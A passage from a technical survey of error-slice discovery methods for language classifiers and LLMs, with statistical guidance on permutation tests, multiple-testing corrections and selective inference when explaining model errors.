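| Toxic comments about religion | 41.2% | 52.4% | 26.7% | 49.9% |

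We can apply the CoLA average to the slice of 100 sentences above. Suppose the model gets 60 of them wrong:

| | Errors | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| No negation | 47 | 33 | 80 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The homogeneity is 13%, and 47 of the 60 errors contain no negation. A reader told that "this slice is about negation" would probably expect most of the sentences, or at least most of the errors, to contain one. On SST-2, the average slice would contain only two or three errors with the named feature per 100 sentences.

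A slice can have low homogeneity even if the clustering worked. The score falls when a slice contains correct answers, so a slice with a negation in every sentence and an accuracy of 40% would score only 60%. A slice could also have several features that each account for some of its errors. But a reader who sees only the label can't distinguish these cases from a slice with no real theme.

High completeness is weak evidence that the errors have been sorted well, because large slices achieve it easily. If all the errors were in a single slice, every feature attached to that slice would have a completeness of 100% and a homogeneity equal to the feature's frequency among all errors. A program that has hardly sorted the errors could therefore produce a homogeneity of 13% and a completeness of 79%.

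Information about the errors didn't make the slices purer on CoLA either. A version of Edisa that clustered only the embeddings reached a homogeneity of 18.6% and a completeness of 84.4%, both higher than the full program's. Hua and colleagues still rank the full program first, because they combine the two scores and multiply the result by the share of features that are significant in at least one slice. A program therefore scores higher if it attaches more features. If we average their combined scores without that factor, the embedding-only version scores 21.9, Edisa 20.8 and Domino 20.2.

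The high homogeneity for comments about religion should also be interpreted cautiously. The features there are groups of people, such as Christians or Muslims, and comments about the same group share many words, which may make them easier to cluster than sentences with a negation. But homogeneity may also be high because Hua and colleagues rebalanced these datasets so that half the comments mentioned at least one such group, which made the features much more common.

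### When a coherent slice has the wrong name

Even a slice with an obvious theme can mislead people. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 groups of photos and asked them to describe where an object detector failed. Some groups came from Domino or a similar program, PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of errors. The researchers then found new photos that matched each description and measured the detector's accuracy on them.

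People gave correct descriptions more often for the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot than for the random errors, so clustering helped. But a description that fitted more of the photos in a slice was not significantly more likely to be correct. This makes sense, because a slice might consist entirely of snowy street scenes even if the detector does just as well on snowy scenes elsewhere. People also often described the same slice differently.

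The study used photos and only 15 participants, so we can't infer from it how often linguistic descriptions are wrong. But the same check would work for text. An analyst who names a slice "negation" can collect new sentences with a negation and see whether the model does worse on them than on other sentences.

### The limits of Edisa

Hua and colleagues acknowledge that Edisa works directly only with encoder models like BERT, which turn a text into an embedding and are often used to choose among fixed labels. It can't be applied directly to GPT-style models, which write text. Edisa also handles only classification, where each text has a gold label and the model assigns a confidence to each possible label. The gap $E$ has no obvious equivalent for an essay or a computer program.

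They also point out that Edisa puts each text into only one slice, and that DEIM assumes a single feature can represent a slice. Sentences rarely fit this scheme. The earlier example about the "terrific" video has several of the listed features, so it belongs in several slices if a model makes mistakes with each of them.

The amount of labeled data also limits Edisa, which became less accurate when it had fewer labeled texts to learn from. Hua and colleagues recommend having at least twice as many labeled texts as texts to check. An analyst with a few hundred labeled texts would have only a handful per slice with the default of 128 slices.

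### What clusters of errors follow

A clustering program can only use differences that are present in the embedding. Otey, Biester and Wilson (2025), in *Representing and Clustering Errors in Offensive Language Detection*, compared four ways of representing errors. They trained one BERT variant to recognize hate speech in English (89% accuracy) and another to recognize hateful or abusive tweets in Levantine Arabic (88% accuracy). They then clustered only the errors, 196 in English and 106 in Arabic.

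When they used the last layer of the trained model as the embedding, the clusters mostly grouped errors by the model's wrong prediction. In English, 97% of the errors were in a cluster where most examples had received the same prediction. Such clusters separate false alarms from missed hate speech, which an analyst could do without clustering. According to Otey and colleagues, Edisa uses this kind of embedding too. Eyuboglu and colleagues had also found that it worked poorly for photos, scoring almost 15 points lower than general-purpose embeddings.

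Otey and colleagues got different clusters with Sentence-BERT, a program trained to give similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings. The English comments mostly clustered by the group they were about, such as a religion or a gender, but the researchers saw no pattern in the Arabic clusters.

They also asked a large language model to list linguistic features that might have caused each error, such as unusual spelling or the form of a question, and clustered embeddings of those lists. To test whether the clusters made sense to people, they showed participants four texts from one cluster and one "intruder" from another cluster. Three participants answered each question, and it counted as solved if at least two of them picked out the intruder.

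| Representation of the error | English: solved | Arabic: solved |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer of the trained model | 27.8% | 15.8% |
| Sentence-BERT | 67.6% | 12.5% |
| Features listed by a language model | 34.3% | 31.6% |
| Sentence-BERT and listed features | 67.6% | 17.6% |

For English, adding the linguistic features to Sentence-BERT made no difference. People could recognize a cluster by whom the comments were about, and clusters based on the features alone were much harder to recognize. For Arabic, the listed features worked best. Otey and colleagues suggest this is because their Arabic embedding model was trained on Modern Standard Arabic. The tweets were in dialect, but the language model wrote its feature lists in Modern Standard Arabic.

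The Arabic scores are hard to interpret, however. Otey and colleagues compare them with a chance level of 20%, which is right for one person guessing among five texts. If three people guess independently, at least two find the intruder only about 10% of the time. The true chance level may lie between these values, because people can share the same wrong hunch. The percentages also suggest there were few questions, since 31.6%, for example, would be 6 out of 19.

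An intruder test also shows only that a cluster has a recognizable theme, not that the theme is related to the errors. Because the researchers clustered only errors, a cluster of comments about religion might have formed just because such comments are common in the dataset.

### Asking a person which texts belong together

If embeddings don't record the right differences clearly enough, a person can help. In *active slice discovery*, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, the program picks an example and a person judges whether it belongs to the same slice as earlier ones. The program uses the answer to refine the slice, then picks another example.

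Zhang and colleagues tested this on toxic comments, using representations from inside Llama 3.1, an openly available language model with 8 billion parameters. Some slices consisted of comments about a group, such as women or Christians, and others of comments with a certain reaction, such as "disagree" or "sad". The program needed a few hundred answers to recognize the slices about groups, but its recognition of some reaction slices hardly improved with fewer than 1,000. The researchers suggest that slices with similar words are easier to identify. This fits the English clusters of offensive comments, and it suggests that a feature with no typical vocabulary, such as a long-distance dependency, might also be hard to learn.

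The program learned fastest when a person labeled the examples it classified with the least confidence. Its best accuracy on the "disagree" slice was 85.8%, after a person had labeled 250 of the 12,504 available examples. This saves a lot of labeling, but accuracy can be misleading for a small slice. If only 15% of comments belonged to the slice, a program that put no comments in it would be 85% accurate. The 85.8% is also probably somewhat optimistic, because it is the highest score on the test data across all the numbers of labels tried.

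The researchers defined these slices in advance and used existing labels in place of a person's answers. The experiment therefore shows how efficiently a program can find more members of a known group. It doesn't show that the program can discover a new kind of error, or that Llama makes more mistakes on the comments it finds.

### Slices for models that write

*BehaviorBox* (2025) is one of two newer programs that drop the requirement that a model choose from fixed labels. It is often unclear whether a single piece of generated text is "wrong", so BehaviorBox looks for groups of text on which one language model does better than another. A slice is then a group of text where the two models differ in performance, though both might do well on it, or both badly.

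*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that fix software bugs. Each attempt has a clear outcome, because the repaired program either passes its tests or fails. The method looks for slices on which the model mostly succeeds or mostly fails, by trying many groupings and repeatedly improving the best ones. Its slices were more consistent than those from a Gaussian mixture, the kind of clustering that Edisa builds on. This is not too surprising, since the method optimizes consistency directly.

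Muse and colleagues group the bug reports by what the model did, not by the reports' language. Their measures include how often the model switched between reading code, editing it and running tests, and how many of the files changed in the correct repair were also changed by the model. A slice might therefore contain attempts in which the model edited the wrong files, whatever the wording of the bug reports. To explain such a slice by a linguistic feature, an analyst would still have to compare the reports inside it with those outside.

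## Explanations written in free text by people and language models

To find out what the bug reports in a slice have in common, an analyst could read them, compare them with reports outside the slice, and write down what seems different. Reading can reveal features that nobody thought to list. In an example from *SEAL* (Rajani, Liang and colleagues, 2022), a small model that sorted Yelp reviews into positive and negative did badly on reviews by customers who had expected a bad experience but had a good one. None of the 38 features listed by Hua and colleagues captures this mismatch, and no standard tagger or parser would detect it.

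In the usual procedure, an analyst shows a person or a language model some errors and some correct cases, asks for a description of the difference, and then scores how well the description separates the two groups. The scoring is easy to skip because a fluent description of a few dozen texts usually sounds right.

### Proposing descriptions and scoring them

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, worked out a version of this procedure for any two collections of text:

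1. Show GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, five texts from each collection and ask it to complete a sentence that starts "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Repeat this with other texts to get 60 candidate descriptions.
2. Draw 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection. For each pair and each candidate, ask a second model which text the description fits better.
3. Report the five candidates with the highest scores.

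The score of a description $s$ is its average result over the pairs:

$$\text{score}(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[h_s(x_1, x_0)]$$

Here $h_s$ is 1 if the description fits the text from group 1 better, 0 if it fits the one from group 0 better, and ½ if the second model rates both texts equally. A useless description scores about 0.5. For a yes-or-no feature that occurs in a share $p_1$ of group 1 and $p_0$ of group 0, the score is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p_1 - p_0)$. In the earlier table, the passive occurs in 40% of the errors and 17.8% of the correct cases, so the description "is in the passive" would score 0.61. This is also its ROC-AUC, because both measures compare random pairs.

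Zhong and colleagues tested the procedure on 54 datasets that divide texts into two classes, such as texts about sports and other texts. People had already described the classes, and the procedure succeeded if any of its top five descriptions was close to a human one. A mid-sized GPT-3 without the scoring step succeeded on 4 datasets (7%). Adding the scoring step raised this to 17 (31%). Training GPT-3 on 302 example descriptions raised it to 33 (61%), and a larger GPT-3 reached 41 (76%). On 7 of the other 13 datasets, the larger model's best description was correlated with the right one but meant something else. For example, texts about earthquakes might be described as "people need shelter".

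A model's errors are harder to describe than classes such as texts about sports, because errors and correct answers often look much alike. A description of a real difference may then score little better than a useless one that fits by chance. With 400 pairs, the score of a useless description typically falls within 0.025 of 0.5, and the best of 60 useless descriptions would reach about 0.56.

An analyst who uses a fixed list of 38 features can correct for 38 tests, but someone who reads a slice of the data and writes a one-sentence explanation has considered and dropped many other ideas without recording them. Nobody can count those ideas, so the only safe check is to test the explanation on texts that person hasn't seen.

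### Descriptions based only on errors

SEAL, a program by Rajani and colleagues, starts with the roughly 2% of texts on which a model has the highest loss, those where it gave the gold label the least probability. SEAL clusters these texts by the model's own embeddings and prompts GPT-3 to write a short label for each cluster. The prompts include no correct cases for comparison. GPT-3 often gave generic labels, such as "customer reviews of products", to clusters of more than 25 texts, so the researchers kept splitting clusters above that size.

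They then measured the model's accuracy on every text in the evaluation data that matched a label. These are four of the 16 results they published, for three small models:

| Label | Matching texts | Accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club reviews | 574 | 90% | 95% |
| Waterfront business reviews | 11 | 72% | 95% |
| SD card reviews | 13 | 61% | 89% |
| Reviews of movies starring "Bill" | 644 | 79% | 86% |

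The matching texts include the ones that suggested the label, which exaggerates the gaps in error rate. The model got only three waterfront reviews wrong, and GPT-3 may have written the label after seeing those three. Even for clubs, where the model made about 57 errors, up to 24 of them could have come from the original cluster. Without those 24, the error rate would be 6%, compared with 5% overall. A gap would remain for "Bill" after the same correction, at about 18% against 14%, but it is hard to see why an actor's name would make a review difficult. Rajani and colleagues also left generic labels out of their results, so we can't tell how often the labeling failed.

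Some cluster labels exposed mistakes in the data. A cluster labeled "terrible food" contained reviews whose gold label was positive, and in many such cases the model's negative prediction was right.

A more basic limitation of SEAL is that its prompt asks GPT-3 for "topics or concepts" rather than linguistic features. If all the reviews in a cluster contained a double negation, GPT-3 would probably still have reported what the reviews were about. Rajani and colleagues also did not test SEAL on tasks that depend on function words, such as "not" and "by".

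### Refining a description

*DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) clusters texts by meaning and uses two language models to describe the clusters where a classifier's error rate is above average. GPT-3.5 describes a cluster, and Mixtral, an open model, checks which texts inside and outside the cluster fit the description. GPT-3.5 then uses the results to rewrite the description. The process stops when the description fits more than 80% of the texts inside the cluster and less than 20% of those outside, or after five rounds.

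A description can meet this threshold even when most of the texts it fits are outside the cluster. If a cluster contains 50 of 2,000 texts, a description at the limit fits 40 texts inside it and 390 outside, so only 9% of the texts it fits belong to the cluster. The loop also identifies what sets the cluster apart without ever comparing errors with correct cases, so the description may have nothing to do with why the classifier fails there.

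Menon and Srivastava judged the descriptions mainly by whether they helped to repair the classifier. GPT-3.5 wrote 1,000 new training texts, guided either by a description or only by examples from the cluster. They also tried keywords, in a loose imitation of the method by Hua and colleagues that used none of its linguistic features. The table gives the accuracy of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, averaged over five runs:

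| Guide for the new texts | Question types | News topics | Sentiment of Covid tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new texts | 58.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Examples only | 78.0% | 80.7% | 48.1% |
| Keywords | 75.7% | 80.8% | 49.3% |
| First description | 79.0% | 81.0% | 48.6% |
| Refined description | 79.2% | 83.4% | 49.1% |

Most of the improvement on question types and news topics came from the new texts themselves. Refined descriptions had a clear advantage only on news topics, and keywords did slightly better on the tweets. When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions instead of GPT-3.5, refinement made little difference. Accuracy on news topics was 86.4% with the first description and 86.9% with the refined one, and accuracy on question types was 81.1% with the first and 79.6% with the refined one.

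The effect of refinement is also hard to see in the one news example that Menon and Srivastava print in full. The first description mentions articles that "discuss legal and regulatory challenges" in technology, and in the refined version such issues "are debated". Menon and Srivastava consider the refined version more precise, but sorting articles by this difference would be difficult.

### Coherent descriptions that turn out to be false

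Unlike these experiments, Johnson and colleagues' study of photos directly tested whether the model does worse on the group a description names. The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. The study used 40 slices, half from Domino and half from PlaneSpot, and 20 random samples of errors for comparison.

Every group contained photos of one kind of object, such as giraffes or broccoli, that an image model was supposed to detect. Participants each reviewed 12 groups. They looked at 20 photos per group with the model's misses outlined in red, wrote where they thought the model did badly, and marked the photos that fitted their description. Three people described each group, which produced 180 hypotheses.

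To check a hypothesis, the researchers searched for photos similar to the description and selected up to 40 that matched it. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical photos of the same object. They described the photos as a new sample, but these apparently came from the same large collection that the slice discovery programs had searched, so some overlap is possible. They dropped 44 hypotheses that had fewer than 15 matching photos, which left 136 to check.

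| Source of the photos | Correct hypotheses | Standard error | Photos that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The order of the three stayed the same when the researchers changed the 20-point threshold.

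The slices from PlaneSpot and Domino were equally coherent, with an average of about 13 of the 20 photos fitting the description. But people's hypotheses were wrong about half the time with PlaneSpot and about a quarter of the time with Domino. Coherence didn't predict which hypotheses were correct within the two sets either. The correlation between the number of fitting photos and correctness was only 0.06 (p = 0.60). When at least 15 photos fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall for the two programs.

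Johnson and colleagues suggest that the programs cause this problem because they are designed to look for errors. Such a program will pick the photos of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and leave out those it got right. A program could likewise build a slice from the passive sentences a model misclassified and leave out those it classified correctly.

Three people described each slice from the two programs. They all agreed on only 25% of the slices and gave three different descriptions for 30%. A single analyst's description is therefore one of several plausible interpretations.

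In the closest experiment on text, Menon and Srivastava gave 24 people either Discern's description of a cluster or some examples from it, and asked them whether new texts belonged to the same cluster. People were right 79.2% of the time with a description and 62.5% with examples. But the study didn't test whether the descriptions were correct about the classifier's errors.

### How model-written descriptions hold up on new questions

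Two later studies tested language models' descriptions on questions that those models had not seen. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted Zhong and colleagues' method to errors. They showed GPT-4o 50 questions that another model had answered wrongly and 50 it had answered correctly, asked for 20 likely weaknesses, and kept those on which the other model had the lowest accuracy in the available data. They compared this with a method in which a language model describes the skill that each question requires, a clustering program groups similar skills into a tree, and a statistical test picks out groups with low accuracy.

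On held-out mathematics questions and user requests, the weaknesses from the tree were consistently more severe than those GPT-4o proposed after reading errors. In the tree, GPT-4o mini got 49.1% of questions on trigonometry in geometric figures right, compared with 75.1% on counting combinations. The tests in the tree do not correct for the number of groups, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, so the results on held-out questions are more trustworthy than the tests.

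Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *TIDE* with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They had GPT-5.2 read errors and correct cases from four benchmarks and describe each model's weaknesses. If a description is right, the model should do clearly worse on new questions that match it. Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy on matching questions was on average only 1.5 points below the model's overall accuracy. In four combinations, the model did better on the questions that matched its supposed weaknesses than it did overall.

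Their own program, TIDE, never shows GPT-5.2 which questions a model got wrong. GPT-5.2 reads the questions with their reference answers and proposes ten ways of dividing them, for example by subject or by the number of reasoning steps. It then assigns every question to a group under each proposal. Only at this point does the program look at the results, to choose the division that best separates successes from failures, and it repeats the process within each group. For a single model and a division into two groups, the main part of the score works out as

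$$\text{gain} = q\,(1-q) \times \text{lift}^2$$

where $q$ is the share of questions in one of the groups. The passives in the earlier table have a gain of $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.125^2$, or 0.0025. The questions with long chains of lookups, where Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lift of 57.5 points, would have a gain of 0.083. TIDE also penalizes lopsided divisions and, when it compares several models, rewards divisions on which they differ.

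On new questions, accuracy in the weak groups that TIDE found averaged 12.9 points below the overall level, with gaps ranging from 1.4 to 37.9 points. When Chen and colleagues chose at random among GPT-5.2's proposals, the average gap in that experiment fell from 13.6 points to 1.5. GPT-5.2 was therefore a useful source of ideas, but most of them had little to do with where the models failed, and counts of right and wrong answers were needed to identify the few that did.

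Most of the groups concern subjects and skills, such as contract law or arithmetic with large numbers, so the figures might differ for grammatical features, but the same approach would work. An analyst can ask a language model to suggest features that no list contains, like the mismatch between expectation and experience in the Yelp reviews, and have it mark every text for each feature without telling it which texts had errors. The analyst can then calculate the lift of each suggested feature as for any other, though mistakes in the marking can distort it, as a parser's mistakes can.

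### Describing what went wrong in the answer

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) argue in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* that descriptions of the texts a model receives can't explain a failure on their own, because a model can get a question on differential equations wrong by misreading it, miscalculating or leaving out part of the answer. Their method, ErrorMap, uses a language model to compare each wrong answer with the reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. The language model lists the steps a correct answer needs, finds the first major mistake and gives it a short label. ErrorMap then sorts the labels into categories, which it can divide further.

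Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied this to about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 datasets and found 17 categories of error, which they call ErrorAtlas. The largest were missing a required element (15.6%), misinterpreting the task (11.5%) and errors in logical reasoning (9.1%). On three benchmarks meant to test difficult reasoning or knowledge, they judged that about 44% of the errors were more technical, such as miscalculations and miscounts.

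Ashury-Tahan and colleagues asked another language model to check the explanations, and it accepted 91%. To test stability, they reworded the prompt, ran the analysis again and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. In 45 pairs the idea was the same, in 30 one label was more specific than the other, and in 25 the labels named different errors. If each answer has only one first major mistake, at least one label in each of those 25 pairs is wrong. That would make at least 12.5% of the 200 labels wrong, more than the 9% that the checking model rejected. The researchers point out that some mistakes fit several descriptions, and acknowledge that using language models to analyze language models is somewhat circular.

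An explanation can also rest on a doubtful gold label. One question asked what the drug Tasmar contains. GPT-4o named the active ingredient, tolcapone, and described its use, but the reference answer also listed 13 inactive ingredients. ErrorMap labeled this an omission, though many people would have been satisfied with GPT-4o's answer.

ErrorMap labels only wrong answers, so its percentages don't show which problems are over-represented among them. Omissions may be just as common in answers marked correct, if the omitted details didn't affect the score. To find out, an analyst would have to run the same analysis on correct answers, without telling the language model which answers were correct.

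## Testing whether an over-represented feature could be chance

A candidate feature may come from a fixed list, a cluster or a language model's suggestion. Its lift is almost never exactly zero, even if the feature is unrelated to the errors. Before explaining a lift, an analyst needs to know how large the lifts of irrelevant features tend to be in the same data.

### The exact test for a yes-or-no feature

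The formula for the 200 passives works for any yes-or-no feature. If $n$ texts contain $E$ errors and $m$ of the texts have the feature, the chance that a shuffle puts exactly $a$ errors on texts with the feature is

$$P(a) = \binom{E}{a}\binom{n-E}{m-a} \Big/ \binom{n}{m}$$

and the lift for that count is

$$\text{lift}(a) = \frac{a}{m} - \frac{E-a}{n-m}$$

The p-value is the sum of $P$ over every count whose lift is at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

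For example, suppose a model gets 5 of 20 sentences wrong. Six of the 20 contain a negation, and 4 of the 5 errors are among those six. There are 38,760 ways to choose 6 sentences out of 20:

| Errors among the six | Ways | Probability | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,005 | 12.9% | −35.7 |
| 1 | 15,015 | 38.7% | −11.9 |
| 2 | 13,650 | 35.2% | +11.9 |
| 3 | 4,550 | 11.7% | +35.7 |
| 4 | 525 | 1.4% | +59.5 |
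| 5 | 15 | 0.04% | +83.3 |

Only the last two rows have a lift of 59.5 points or more, so the p-value is 540/38,760, or 1.4%. With three errors among the six, it would be 26%, because it would also include the row with zero errors, which has an equally large lift in the other direction. An analyst who only cares about features that go with more errors can ignore the other direction, lowering the 26% to 13%, but has to decide this before seeing the result.

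### Shuffling a graded feature

Features such as tree depth have no simple formula, but shuffling works the same way. Suppose a model is tested on eight sentences. The three it gets wrong have parse trees with depths of 7, 9 and 11, and the other five have depths of 4, 5, 6, 6 and 8. The average depths are 9 and 5.8, a difference of 3.2.

There are 56 ways to choose three sentences as the errors. Two of them give a difference of 3.2 or more, the real one and the one that picks the depths 8, 9 and 11. Two more give a difference of −3.2 or less, because the depths 4 and 5 can be combined with either of the two 6s. The p-value is therefore 4/56, or 7.1%.

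With 100 errors among 1,000 sentences, nobody can list all the arrangements, so a program draws some at random. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, recommends counting the real arrangement as one of the shuffles:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{shuffles with a difference at least as large}}{1 + \text{all shuffles}}$$

The p-value can then never be zero, and with 999 shuffles it cannot be below 0.001. This limit matters when an analyst tests many features and needs very small p-values. Mildenberger suggests running a few thousand shuffles first, then many more for only the features that look promising.

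### What many tests cost

A 5% threshold sets the false alarm rate for a single test, but DEIM tests every feature in every error slice. Hua and colleagues report the share of features that were significant in at least one slice. For Edisa, this share was between 50% and 81% on their six standard English datasets. The percentages are all whole sixteenths, so Hua and colleagues probably tested 16 features. They don't report how many error slices there were, so we have to assume a number.

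With 20 error slices, there would be 320 tests, and 16 of them would succeed by chance. A feature unrelated to the errors would be significant in at least one slice with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

so we would expect about 10 of the 16 features to pass. But DEIM ignores features that are less common inside the slice, which halves the false alarm rate to 2.5% if its permutation test counts differences in both directions. Eight tests would then succeed by chance, and each feature would have a 40% chance of passing somewhere, or about 6 features out of 16.

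Edisa's results correspond to 8 to 13 features. With 20 slices, chance could easily explain the lower results. It could also explain 13 features at the 5% rate, but hardly at the 2.5% rate. These conclusions depend on the number of slices. At the 5% rate, half of all irrelevant features would pass with 14 slices, and 81% would pass with 33. At the 2.5% rate, reaching the same percentages would take 28 and 66 slices.

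The calculation is rough because it treats the tests as independent. Small slices and rare features also produce fewer false alarms than the threshold allows. In the example with 20 sentences, no count has a p-value between 1.4% and 26%, so a test at 5% would raise a false alarm only 1.4% of the time. Still, a high share of significant features is not evidence that Edisa explains errors until it is compared with the share expected by chance.

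Searches over word combinations run far more tests than this. Hedderich and colleagues point out that most rule-mining methods find millions of rules even in pure noise.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but it misses many real patterns. With 320 tests, a feature would need a p-value below 0.05/320, or about 0.00016, and a shuffling program would need at least 6,400 shuffles to produce one that small.

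The *Benjamini–Hochberg* rule is less strict, because it limits the false discovery rate instead. An analyst sorts the $L$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank $r$ with the limit $qr/L$, where $q$ is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. The table shows a made-up list of eight features with $q = 5\%$:

| Rank | Feature | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negation | 0.002 | 0.00625 |
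| 2 | Passive | 0.011 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | Tree depth | 0.020 | 0.01875 |
| 4 | Relative clause | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| 5 | Length | 0.045 | 0.03125 |
| 6 | Past tense | 0.21 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | Quantifier | 0.48 | 0.04375 |
| 8 | Comparison | 0.77 | 0.05 |

The analyst finds the last row whose p-value is within its limit, here the relative clause, and reports that feature and every feature above it. This includes tree depth, even though its p-value is above its own limit. The analyst would report five features without a correction and only negation with the Bonferroni correction.

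The limits compare the number of features that pass with the number expected to pass by chance. If none of the eight features mattered, we would expect $8 \times 0.025 = 0.2$ of them to have a p-value of 0.025 or less. Four of the eight do, and 0.2 is 5% of four. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

The density of names and similar phrases had a p-value of 0.008 in questions about long documents. With 34 candidate features, we would expect $34 \times 0.008$, or about 0.27, to have a p-value this low by chance, so the result is not significant after correcting for multiple tests, even before the holdout check.

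The *max-T* rule limits the chance of even one false finding, as Bonferroni does, but also accounts for overlap between features. A program shuffles the errors, calculates every feature's lift using that same shuffle, and records the largest lift. It repeats this many times. A feature passes if its real lift is larger than the recorded lift in at least 95% of the shuffles.

We can do the same with the p-values in the table by recording the smallest one in each shuffle. If the eight features were unrelated, the smallest would be below 0.0064 in 5% of the shuffles, and with that cutoff only negation would pass. But long sentences tend to have deep trees, so a shuffle that produces a small p-value for one of these features tends to produce a small one for the other. If the eight features overlapped enough to behave like three unrelated ones, the cutoff would rise to about 0.017, and the passive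 would pass too.

If a rule compares lifts instead of p-values, rare features raise the lift that common features need to pass, because rare features have larger lifts by chance. In 80 texts with an error rate of 36%, the lift of an irrelevant feature has a standard deviation of about 11 points if half the texts have the feature, but 18 points if only eight do.

Benjamini–Hochberg suits an analyst who plans to follow up each finding and can tolerate a few false leads. Max-T is safer if every finding will be published as a weakness of the model. *evalci* (2026), a free program for comparing language models, offers Benjamini–Hochberg and a refined version of Bonferroni, and applies them to every comparison, not just those an analyst would like to report.

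### Slices formed and tested on the same texts

These corrections assume that the groups exist before anyone looks at the data. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) show what happens when an analyst uses the same data to choose a group and to measure it. They calculated 90% confidence intervals, ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time, in simulated data:

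| What the analyst measured | No real differences | Strong real differences |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate with the highest result | 0.9% | 89% |
| The average in a group found by a decision tree | 36% | 91% |
| The difference between two clusters | 37% | 91% |

Reusing the data did little harm when the differences were strong, because the analysis would have picked the same groups anyway. When there were no differences, it picked groups that stood out by chance. Reuse therefore does the most harm when patterns are weak, which is when an analyst most needs a test.

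Error slices can look meaningful by chance because a program selects them for their low accuracy. Suppose we divide 1,024 texts at random into 128 slices of eight, and the model is wrong on a quarter of all texts. On average, about 3.5 slices will have five or more errors, and so an accuracy below 50%, even though the division was random. On new texts, the error rate in those slices would be 25%. Edisa uses the errors to form its slices, so it should produce many more slices with low accuracy than a random division would.

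Clustering creates a second problem, which a holdout set doesn't always solve. If we draw 100 numbers from a single bell curve and split them at the middle, the upper half will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the lower half on average. Randomly shuffling the numbers between the halves would almost never produce such a large gap, so the p-value is tiny even though there is only one group. If we draw 100 new numbers and split them at the same point, the gap will be just as large.

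*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) shows both effects with clusters. The researchers grouped 100 points drawn from a single bell curve into three clusters, and the usual test found far too many differences between them. The same thing happened when they formed the clusters on one half of the data and assigned the other half to those clusters for testing, because they used the same measurements to assign the points and to test for differences.

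Hua and colleagues tested features on the same validation data they used to form the slices. If an embedding encodes sentence length, some slices will consist mainly of long sentences, and length will be a significant feature of those slices. The same would happen on new data. This result shows how the program grouped the sentences but doesn't explain why the model fails on them.

Some statistical tests account for the clustering. Gao and colleagues compare the observed difference only with datasets that would have produced the same two clusters. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends this to one feature at a time, which is the closest match to naming a slice by a feature. However, these tests cover particular clustering methods, and Edisa uses a different one. They also require assumptions about how the measurements vary together. *Selective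 Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) finds that estimating this covariance from the data forces a trade-off between avoiding false alarms and detecting real differences.

An easier test for error analysis is to compare error rates on new texts with and without the feature, as in the earlier check of a slice named "negation". This tests for a difference in errors, which played no part in sorting the new texts into the two groups.

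### Sentences from the same document

Shuffling is unreliable when texts are not independent of each other, as with the passives from a handful of legal documents. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) shows the same problem with word counts in 409 works of British fiction by men and women. The name "Matilda" occurred 408 times in the men's texts, all in one book, and 169 times in the women's, in texts by four authors. A standard test of the difference gave a p-value below 0.0001, while a test that treats each book as a unit gave 0.78.

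That test was a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws whole books at random from the collection, some more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the frequencies each time. Whenever a draw leaves out the one book, the men's count drops to zero, so the result is clearly unreliable.

Lijffijt and colleagues then split the collection at random 500 times, so that there was no real difference to find. If a test works properly, its p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 in this situation. The log-likelihood test, a standard tool for comparing word frequencies, failed this check for 65% of the 3,302 words, while three tests based on whole texts failed it for under 5%. When the researchers shuffled individual words instead of whole texts, only 3.9% of words had log-likelihood p-values that were too low, so the grouping of words into texts had caused most of the problem.

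The false findings can look like sensible explanations. In a word-based test, men used "back", "down", "out" and "up" significantly more often, and Lijffijt and colleagues note that someone could take this as a discovery about men's interest in spatial orientation. With the bootstrap, none of the four differences remained significant after correction for the number of words tested.

Mildenberger found the same problem in 1,844 transcripts of debates in the Irish parliament. He shuffled the transcripts between two groups 100 times, and in most shuffles the word-based test flagged far too many words. His solution is to shuffle whole documents, keeping each document's word counts together.

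Counting a feature only once per text, as in the table of passives, removes part of the problem. "Matilda" would then count for one man and four women, which is an unremarkable difference. But the problem returns if several of the texts come from one document, or if several questions refer to one passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the standard error of a model's average score that takes such groups into account:

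$$SE_{\text{grouped}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c} - \bar s)(s_{j,c} - \bar s)}$$

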